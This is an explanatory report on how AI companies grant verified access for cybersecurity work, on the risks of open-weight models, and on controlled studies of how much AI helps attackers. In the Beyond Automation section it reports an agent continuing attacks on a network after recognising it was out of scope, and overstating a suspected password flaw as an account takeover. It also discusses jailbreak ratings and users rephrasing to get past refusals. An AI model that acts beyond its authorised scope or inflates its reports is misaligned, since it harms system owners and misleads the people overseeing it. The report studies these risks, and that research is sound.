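Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. This list is shorter than Fable 5's prohibited category and omits writing malware and hiding from antivirus software. Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete, but the omissions suggest that an approved red team can get help with some things that Fable 5 refuses to do for anyone. Red teams would need such help to imitate a capable attacker convincingly.

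Most penetration testers work for clients, but approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems and any bug bounty work it does independently. A testing firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. Its staff may use the model for a client, but the client may not write prompts or see the raw output, and may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Otherwise, one approved firm could pass its access to thousands of people Anthropic hasn't checked.

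Anthropic also worries about criminals taking over an approved account. Even Defense Access users must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and the requirements become stricter on 15 December 2026. Organisations in the higher tiers must run background checks on staff and use devices that the organisation controls.

Businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks repairs. This route restricts the task more than the user, giving businesses the strongest model for defence without unrestricted access to it.

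### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures could also hinder legitimate security work, so the pilot offered wider access based on identity and trust. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

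By August the company had reorganised verified access into two tiers of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as sorting through reported vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Users who don't apply for either can still get help reviewing and repairing code.

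Companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Red is open only to organisations, although a few individuals have it as an exception. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended work, the risks, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Which models a tier affects depends on how new they are. The rules in late 2026 were as follows:

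| Models | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, but only with separate approval |

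Blue covers GPT-6 Sol but not its successors, so an independent researcher who has only Blue gets no extra help from OpenAI's newest models. This has made OpenAI's distinction between individuals and organisations more important over time. At Anthropic, the same researcher could apply for Defense Access and use Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards, though not for a full penetration test.

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also switch it on before making a request. Otherwise, the standard safeguards apply. Like Anthropic, OpenAI normally grants access only for internal work. It has a separate partner scheme for companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike that want to build the models into products for their customers.

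Approved users must also agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids using the company's services to help compromise "the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". The policy also forbids dual-use work if the user has malicious intent or acts "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Using an exploit that was acceptable during a client's test can therefore violate the policy once the client's permission expires. Daybreak users need explicit permission to test a system that belongs to someone else, and OpenAI's approval of the user doesn't count as that permission.

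### What changed in OpenAI's test

In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained for exploit development and advanced security research. OpenAI also tested internally how often different versions agreed to help with advanced work, such as combining several exploits into one attack, getting past a login, or gaining higher privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of the requests and standard GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. The version available through Daybreak Blue responded to 2%.

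Axios describes the Blue version as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. If that is accurate, most of Blue's refusals probably came from its training, since it still refused almost everything without those guardrails. Verifying users' identities and relaxing the guardrails would then do little for advanced work, and OpenAI would need a differently trained model to support that work.

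However, OpenAI intends Blue for other kinds of work, so its low score on exploit requests is partly deliberate and doesn't mean that an incident responder with Blue would be refused 98% of the time. The test also measured only whether a model would take on a request, not whether its answer worked or whether the person asking deserved help.

The extra training made the model more capable as well as more willing to help. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* reports that the new model beat GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. An attacker could have combined them to escape the browser's protections, but Google has fixed the problem. Approved organisations therefore get a stronger tool,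 which would do more damage if they misused it or lost control of their accounts.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates the cybersecurity abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High", and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the next level, "Critical". OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said Astra could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. During testing, it found two such flaws and used them together.

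The rating led OpenAI to restrict what Astra would do for the public and who could use its most advanced cybersecurity features. The company delayed the model's release to add safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that it planned a public version but would limit those features to a small group of testers. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop actions the user hadn't authorized.

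OpenAI warned that the extra safeguards might also flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action. But when another program is using Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops, which could be a serious nuisance if it has been running for hours.

Under the later Daybreak rules, an organisation needs Red approval before its staff can get fewer refusals from Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6 Cyber is harder to get because, besides the separate approval, OpenAI requires a verified security setup and, for API access, a list of the network addresses that requests may come from.

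### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its own scheme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September 2026. It combines a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with CodeMender, an agent that finds vulnerabilities and writes fixes for them. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says more than 650 partners were taking part. The program prioritises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology to give them a head start on attackers, as coordinated disclosure does for software makers.

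For Fairwind, Google gives priority to organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, while Anthropic grants Red Team Access based more on proof of skill and professional standing. A hospital network might therefore be a strong candidate for Fairwind even if it employs no well-known security researchers, while a small testing firm might do better with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical operations. Approved organisations may use the model for dual-use tasks such as authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, as long as the purpose is defence or academic research. They may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must keep track of which employees use the model and may not share or resell it.

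The programme has no separate application for individuals. Applicants go through the team that manages their Google Cloud account, and anyone who isn't a customer has to become one. Google Cloud customers outside the programme can still use CodeMender with publicly available models to repair their code. As at Anthropic and OpenAI, repair work is open to many more people than attack work.

### Why released weights need a different approach

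Filters and account checks depend on the company running the model on its own servers. Moonshot and some other companies release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published. These companies can still check customers who use their own services, but a person they turn away can download the same model. They can't force people who run their own copies to use a filter, and they can't take the copies back if they later discover misuse.

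A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but this isn't a dependable safeguard because anyone with the weights can train the model further to weaken or remove its refusals. The open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused anything to begin with. A company that wants to publish weights and still reduce the danger therefore has a strong reason to limit what the model learns.

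Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

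The removal had a measurable effect, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. This is probably because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot is unlikely to want to remove. One overall score also doesn't show which skills the model lost. A 9.5-point drop might matter a great deal if the model can no longer do the most dangerous tasks, but very little if it fails only at tasks that other tools already do well.

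An attacker could try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on exploits from public collections. That takes money and expertise, so removing the knowledge probably hinders amateurs more than well-funded groups. It also limits defenders, because Moonshot would have to train a more capable version of the public weights separately before it could give one to a verified penetration tester.

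Open-weight releases also affect what companies with account checks allow. Anthropic's rule on vulnerability searches depends on what other widely available models can find, so a capable new model from Moonshot can turn a high-risk search on Fable into a low-risk one. In the Amazon case, Anthropic had already cited Kimi K2.7 as evidence that Fable 5 had revealed nothing new.

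## Which professional norms do AI policies follow, and which do they leave out?

AI companies took many of their rules for verified users from penetration testing. Their rules for the public don't closely match those of any older institution. Almost anyone can use a public model or enter a competition, but the model refuses much of what a competition allows. The table compares the settings on the five things an institution can control.

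| Setting | Content | Person | Authorization | Place | Accountability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Whatever the rules of engagement allow | Usually a professional, often with certificates | The owner signs for named systems | The client's real systems | Logs, a report and a contract |
| Security course | Sometimes as far as writing malware | Enrolled students | The teacher supplies or approves the targets | Usually an isolated laboratory | University discipline |
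| Competition | Almost anything that solves the puzzle | Almost anyone | The organisers designate the targets | Machines built for the contest | Disqualification |
| Exploit publication on GitHub | Working exploits for real products | Anyone | Not needed for posting | Wherever readers take the code | Restrictions if attackers abuse the code |
| Public AI model | Explanations and repairs, few exploits | Almost anyone | The company has only the user's word | Often the user's own machine | Blocks and monitoring |
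| AI model with verified access | More attack work at higher tiers | Users or organisations the company has checked | Required, but the company rarely sees proof for each test | Systems the user owns or may test | Retained data and loss of access |

In the older settings, one strong control often allows others to be weak. Competition organisers, for example, choose the targets, so they don't need to ask players about their motives. The company behind a public model knows little about the user, can't confirm that they have permission and often doesn't choose the target, so it relies mainly on restricting content.

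### Borrowed from penetration testing

Anthropic accepts the profession's own credentials for Red Team Access, the tier that includes exploit development. An internal red team can submit certificates such as the OSCP, the GPEN and CREST Registered Tester. A testing firm can submit a CVE credit, an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities that names the firm as a flaw's finder. Full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams, also counts. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

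A certificate shows that someone passed an exam, while a CVE credit shows that they found a real flaw, though not necessarily that they handled it responsibly. A client reference is better evidence of conduct because it comes from someone who trusted the testers with real systems. But Anthropic asks for a reference, or for a redacted contract or test report, only if a firm lacks stronger public evidence. An established firm could meet the evidence requirement with one CVE credit.

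Anthropic requires internal red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, which is close to NIST's advice on who should sign the rules of engagement. But its list of required documents doesn't include a target list, dates or conditions for stopping each test. The two testers arrested in Iowa could honestly have given the same confirmation, because they believed their client had the authority to approve the break-in.

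OpenAI has adapted the idea of scope for AI agents. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorized, then use permission settings to enforce those limits. A written contract relies on testers to stay within scope, whereas software can prevent an agent from leaving it, provided the customer has defined the scope correctly. OpenAI also recommends isolated environments, much like a university's attack laboratory.

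Anthropic has also borrowed from how penetration testers deliver their work. A client normally receives a report, not the testers' tools. Anthropic applies this to products that use its strongest model in the background, arguing that the risk is much lower if customers can receive only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert.

Some of the criteria have little to do with professional skill. Anthropic says it considers whether an applicant might pass the model's capabilities to others, or whether someone could compel the applicant to give them access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria resemble export controls more than the rules of a testing scheme. Britain's CHECK scheme exists to supply testers for government systems, so working for the state helps a tester's standing there, whereas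 having some government customers makes it harder to get Anthropic's approval.

### The same request in different settings

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* showed responses at three levels of access to a request for a proof of concept for an already public vulnerability. The flaw was in React Server Components, software for building websites, and React's developers had announced it in December 2025. The prompt linked to the announcement and asked for an exploit with documentation. OpenAI described the purpose as checking a repair in an authorized environment, but the prompt didn't mention that.

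At the default level, either a filter flagged the conversation or GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit. When the model declined, it offered other help, such as a scanner for affected versions and rules for finding signs of an attack in logs. That would help many defenders, but a scanner that checks version numbers can't prove that an attack no longer works.

With Trusted Access for Cyber, the verified programme that later became Daybreak, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and built a deliberately vulnerable server to run it on. When the user then asked it to attack a live website, it declined and offered to help check systems the user owned.

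GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group of approved partners, also accepted that request. It built a tool for attacking the live address and tested it successfully on a local server. The prompt included the address but not its owner, and the model's published reply contained no question about ownership. OpenAI's programme required users to have permission, but in this short example the user's approved account replaced any check on the specific target.

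A testing firm would first check whether the client's website is in scope. If it is, and the rules of engagement allow exploitation, a tester can write a proof of concept, run it and describe the result in a confidential report. The tester can't attack a site that is out of scope, however widely known the flaw is.

A lecturer could put an old version of the software in an isolated laboratory and ask students to exploit it. The verified GPT-5.5 also produced a vulnerable server to practise on, but it supplied the answer too. A more cautious lecturer could have students explain the flaw and repair it without writing an exploit.

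A competition could use the same flaw as a puzzle. Under picoCTF's rules, players could use any tool against the designated machine, but not against anyone else's website. Publishing the solution afterwards would be riskier than usual, because it might also work on real sites that nobody had updated.

GitHub would let someone post the exploit for research without first asking who they were or whether they had permission to test anything. But its rule depends partly on where the code appears, because GitHub treats npm, its registry for installing JavaScript code, as a place for software people use and not for research.

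Each of these institutions could permit the proof of concept in some form but would forbid an attack on a stranger's website. They differ from the default model mainly on whether an unverified person may have the exploit.

OpenAI's rules have changed since May. OpenAI now lists proof-of-concept exploit development under Daybreak Red, while Daybreak Blue covers tasks such as vulnerability triage and patch validation. Someone with only Blue access might no longer get the exploit that a model wrote at the middle access level in May, especially from OpenAI's newest models.

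Anthropic draws a similar line between checking whether a vulnerability is real, which Defense Access allows, and exploit development, which requires Red Team Access. A minimal proof of concept could count as either.

### Does it matter if the information is public?

Refusing to discuss a vulnerability that anyone can look up seems to inconvenience defenders without stopping attackers. Anthropic partly accepts this argument. It doesn't intend the filters on its public model to block questions about historical vulnerabilities or about security practices found in textbooks or on Wikipedia.

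Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks applies the argument more formally. In the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw is severe in December 2021 but negligible today. If a jailbreak adds no capability, its rating is zero, however easy it is to use. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a simple database attack from common tutorials also received the lowest rating.

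This makes sense for finding flaws, since a public flaw like Log4Shell has already been found. But an attacker who wants to break into a particular hospital also needs an exploit that works on the hospital's version of the software. Writing one from a public description might take days or weeks, and a public exploit might still need changes. A model that does this work helps the attacker, even if every fact it uses is public.

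*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI agents and European product security law, cites an older experiment in which an AI agent exploited 87% of a set of published flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Much of what the agent needed was therefore public, and it did the remaining work itself.

More recent agents can do this with difficult flaws. *Aftershock* (2026) tested whether AI agents could turn 38 published flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, into exploits for Android. The agents produced 17 verified exploits, with a median cost of about $321 and a median time of 14 hours. Only ten of the 38 flaws already had a public exploit of this kind, and the agents ran out of budget on three of those, so at least ten of the 17 successes were for flaws without one.

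Those figures leave out about $1,600 that the researchers spent on screening patches, choosing targets and failed attempts to reproduce flaws. The researchers also knew how to set up the experiment and check the results, so the experiment doesn't show what a beginner could have done. Still, an attacker with a few thousand dollars could afford a good deal of work that used to require a specialist, even when the relevant information was public.

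Speed also matters because many computers remain unpatched for days after a fix comes out. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models exploit N-days, publicly known flaws that some users haven't yet patched. Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, while Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices. Anthropic acknowledged that a real campaign would need more work. But its researchers said one person could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise", according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*.

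Attackers already rely heavily on known flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 20% of the breaches it studied. The security company Mandiant found that exploitation was the most common entry method investigators could identify, at 33%. The paper notes that many of these attacks use known vulnerabilities, slow patching and exposed business software rather than newly discovered flaws. A rule that treated every published flaw as safe to exploit on request would therefore allow AI help with much of what attackers use.

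AI could also make more of those flaws worth exploiting. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that writing and testing an exploit takes about as much work for a program with twenty users as for one with twenty million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If an AI agent greatly reduces that work, an appointment system used by twenty clinics, with flaws that have been public for years, may become worth attacking. This remains a prediction, and Mosk's study of early access to Mythos Preview found that attacks did not double when more exploits became public. The paper that makes the prediction concludes that defenders need AI agents that can hack.

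A better test would consider both what the model reveals and how much work it saves. The refusal framework by Linder and colleagues does this: it considers how much of an attack the answer would complete and how much expertise the user would otherwise need. Repeating a simple exploit from the first page of search results adds little, while adapting a description of a kernel flaw to a particular phone may replace weeks of specialist work. Judging each request in isolation would also miss an attacker who spreads that work over many harmless-looking requests.

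Public availability still matters. If a working exploit for the React flaw is already on GitHub, a refusal may delay attackers and defenders alike only by the time a quick search takes. But publishing an exploit also lets defenders study it and build filters against it. An exploit written in a private chat reaches only the person who asked, so the usual case for publishing exploits doesn't automatically justify generating them on request.

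### No route for learners

AI companies have adopted the security profession's ways of recognising trained testers, but much less of how it trains them. A student preparing for the OSCP needs to practise breaking into machines. Anthropic's public model is supposed to help with certificates and education, but its filters are meant to block hacking and exploit development, which the exam tests. The student can't get Red Team Access on their own.

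A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but the routes into Red Team Access are for internal red teams, government red teams and testing firms. A lecturer with thirty students doesn't fit any of these well, and would also have to arrange background checks and university-controlled devices. OpenAI's position is more encouraging, since it said in May that approved customers could use its models to support security education. However, it doesn't accept individual applicants under 18 or describe a supervised level of access for students.

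The tiers also don't work like the stages of a course, where students earn harder exercises by completing easier ones. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days with stronger evidence, but the evidence it lists doesn't include a record of responsible use at a lower tier. Applicants have to get certificates, CVE credits and client work elsewhere. Users can lose access for misconduct, and OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. The published rules are much clearer about how someone loses trust than about how a beginner could earn it.

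The companies introduce powerful models gradually. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities from the first testers to Daybreak Blue users, but had not done so by late November. A staged release gives OpenAI time to learn about the model, but it doesn't provide users with supervised training in security work.

The companies mostly leave mentoring to employers. Anthropic doesn't require everyone on a testing firm's named team to have a certificate, so a junior tester could use the model alongside experienced colleagues who can explain why a target is out of scope. This is a reasonable substitute for supervision by Anthropic, but it doesn't help a self-taught beginner without a job. Neither company's access rules include the user groups that Pike's interviewees wanted, where students learn the profession's standards from each other.

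AI policies also leave out the freedom to publish. GitHub assumes good intentions by default, while Anthropic's public model helps only when a request looks clearly safe. But OpenAI expected approved partners to use GPT-5.5-Cyber for proofs of concept that they could share in coordinated disclosure. If a partner later publishes one on GitHub, people OpenAI would have refused can download it.

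## How much has AI helped people attack in controlled studies?

AI companies restrict their models from writing exploits because they expect this to help attackers. Measuring how much AI helps requires comparing people who have it with similar people who don't, and few studies have done this for cyberattacks. A randomized trial of 157 people found no clear benefit from 2025 chatbots, but 2026 agents can do much more of an attacker's work.

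### What uplift measures

Uplift here means the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. If 30 out of 100 people break into a practice server with AI, and 20 out of 100 do so without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Success is also 1.5 times as likely with AI, but ratios like this can mislead when few people succeed. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, success becomes three times as likely, but 97 out of 100 people still fail.

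The two groups should differ only in whether they have AI. People who choose to use AI for hacking may be more skilled or enthusiastic than those who don't, in which case they would have done better even without it. Researchers can deal with this by assigning people to the groups at random, so that only chance makes one group stronger than the other.

Uplift in success rate doesn't measure speed. If everyone in both groups breaks into the server but the people with AI take half as long, the uplift is zero. The time saved could still matter to a defender who is trying to install a patch before attackers get in.

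What a model can do alone is different from how much it helps a person. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The range, a practice network for attacks, simulates a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result shows that the models are highly capable, but how much they help a person also depends on whether that person can get access, set them up and avoid refusals.

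Definitions of "uplift" vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institution, count any improvement in human performance as uplift, while the UK institute focuses on bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, which involve no human.

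### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of the 157 participants could use AI. Some participants were novices, while others, called technical participants, had more relevant skills and in some cases a background in cybersecurity.

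Participants tried to complete three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a whole attack. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People used them as chatbots, so they generally had to carry out the model's suggestions themselves. They had eight hours to work on the challenges.

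On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Neither group showed a clear benefit across the three chains, because the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think it came from a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. The Klagenfurt student who attempted competition puzzles with an agent described a similar benefit. Help with getting started is useful, but an attacker must also complete the later steps to break in.

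Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they leave out everyone who failed. For example, if AI helps some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, it could raise the average finishing time even if it saves each person time.

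Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse at least once, and 40% of those (about one in five of all participants with AI) had to rephrase or argue in three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which is realistic for someone using a public chatbot. Its results may underestimate what the same person could do with a similarly capable model that rarely refuses.

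### Why an 18-point gain can be inconclusive

In a group of 40, an 18-point gain is only about seven people. Random assignment could easily have put a few more of the capable people in one group than in the other.

Suppose a trial has 40 people with AI and 40 without, and about half of each group succeeds. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error of the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

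where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 40 people in each group and rates of 0.5, this comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or about 0.22. An uplift of 18 points would therefore have a margin of about 22 points either way. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40.

These group sizes are illustrative, but they are realistic for a trial of 157 people split by both AI access and skill. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people, or 160 in each group. A trial would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 18-point uplift, and four groups instead of two to do so for both novices and technical participants.

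The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because both estimates could be off. In the same illustration, the 13-point gap between their gains would have a margin of error of about 31 points, so RAND's figures are compatible with novices gaining much more than technical participants, about the same, or somewhat less.

AI may still have made a difference despite this statistically insignificant result, and on the easiest chain the benefit could have been large. The harder chains are more informative, because nearly everyone failed in both groups. If only one person in 40 succeeded in each group, the formula would give a margin of about 7 percentage points, though the formula is only approximate when successes are so rare. It is fairly safe to conclude that these chatbots did not enable most participants to complete a difficult attack in the time they had.

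### The same challenges with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and revised its practical message in a second report less than a month later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of under $20.

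The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and did little more than step in when a process got stuck. One model built on progress that a different model had made on a target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues think attackers could similarly build on an earlier intruder's work in real systems that the owners had only partly repaired.

With the agent, users no longer had to carry out a chatbot's suggestions themselves, which had probably held back many people in the trial. When a chatbot suggests a command, the user has to run it, understand any error message and describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. An agent can run the command, read the error and try again, so the user doesn't have to understand each step.

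But the re-test did not measure uplift, because it had no novices and no comparison group. Its only participants were researchers who knew the challenges and could tell when an agent had got stuck. If ordinary novices could get the same results from the agent, the uplift might approach 100 points on the hardest chains, where almost everyone without AI had failed. Sperisen and colleagues think anyone who can install Claude Code could get those results, and they point out that a chatbot can help with the installation. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

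Safeguards could also lower the figure. Anthropic's newer public models have much stricter filters, so a novice who typed the same prompts today might get a refusal. A determined novice could then try an open-weight model. A new trial would need to give current agents to randomly chosen novices, leave the ordinary safeguards on, and count the people who gave up as well as those who succeeded.

Also, nobody defended the practice targets by watching the network for attacks or cutting off the intruder's access. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders, who could also use AI. We can't use a success rate against undefended machines to estimate how often the same attack would succeed against a hospital with a competent security team.

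Because models change quickly, trials like RAND's will often describe models people have already stopped using. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines problems like this through interviews with 16 people who had run studies of human uplift. Participants also differ greatly in how well they use AI, and their ordinary way of working changes as AI becomes more common, so a control group without AI may eventually represent almost nobody. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that people in a control group may secretly use AI, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

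### Penetration testers with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer randomized study, provides much clearer evidence that agents help people who already know something about attacking systems. The researchers paired 40 participants, mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical practice network, with the same written scope.

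The AI group used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from a Chinese company. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it could do authorized testing without frequent safety interruptions. They also gave the agent one attempt at the test on its own, with the same amount of time.

Participants could reach only the network's outer servers from outside. To get further, they had to break into one of those servers and find a way from there to the internal systems. All 40 got into the outer part of the network, but their results differed sharply after that.

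| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 | 73 |

AI raised the share of people who reached internal systems by 50 percentage points. With only 20 people in each group, the formula used earlier gives a margin of error of about 26 points, so the benefit is hard to dismiss as luck. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI also had a higher score and more findings. The probability of such a one-sided result by chance is below 0.001, which meets the strict threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about cause and effect.

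Yet the highest score, 158, belonged to someone without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. People without AI also made 16 findings that nobody in the AI group made, including one critical flaw and ten in the next most serious category. AI tended to lead people along the same path. Of the 13 AI users who reached internal systems, 12 got in through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that no AI user managed to exploit.

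The agent scored higher alone than the average participant with AI, but it never reached an internal system. It spent its time on an application where it made many findings but found no way further in. When the model reported to one participant that it had run out of ways to attack, the participant asked it to search more broadly, and it then found a route to the internal systems. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, so another attempt might have gone better, but these examples show how a person's judgement about when to continue can affect the result.

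The AI group's reports needed more checking. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of its findings, compared with about a fifth of those from people without AI. Some reports claimed more than the testers had demonstrated. In one, the model described a suspected password flaw as a successful account takeover, although nobody had logged in to the account.

The increase in out-of-scope testing may worry clients more. Four participants accounted for 87% of the AI group's out-of-scope actions, but the problem was common even without them. In one case, the model suggested testing a network outside the original scope, and the participant chose that option. The model treated the choice as permission and continued even after recognising that the network was out of scope. A human tester might make the same mistake, but the agent can make dozens of unauthorised attempts before anyone notices. Yu and colleagues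 recommend having software block such actions, because the people supervising the agents throughout often failed to prevent them.

Nobody can attribute the larger uplift to the agent alone, because Yu and colleagues also used a newer model that seldom refused and more experienced participants than RAND's trial did. They tested only one network and one AI setup, and a different network might favour the human who noticed the gateway. Because every participant knew enough to break into the first server, the study doesn't show what a complete beginner could do.

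### Hack The Box's 1,078 teams

The training company Hack The Box has data on far more participants, but the data is weaker evidence of AI's effect. In November 2025, the company ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

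Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, and both kinds of team faced the same challenges, but nobody assigned the teams to use AI. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), written by an entrant who already had experience running a hacking agent called BoxPwnr, describes the AI and human-only contests as separate versions of the event. People who enter an AI contest with their own agent have probably spent time and money preparing, while a human-only team may have signed up out of curiosity, looked at one puzzle and left.

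The headline figure depends heavily on which teams are counted. Hack The Box reports that, across all active teams, AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of only about 1.7. Leaving out unsuccessful teams removes more than half of the human teams but only about a quarter of the AI teams. The company also calculated the 3.2 by averaging the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that very few humans solved could have a big effect.

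Ratios and percentage-point differences can move in opposite directions. AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and human teams solved 19.1%. On the easy challenges, AI teams solved 20.1% and human teams solved 5.9%. As the challenges get harder, the ratio rises from about 2.2 to 3.4, but the difference falls from about 24 points to 14. Someone could use the same results to argue that AI helps more with harder work or that it helps less.

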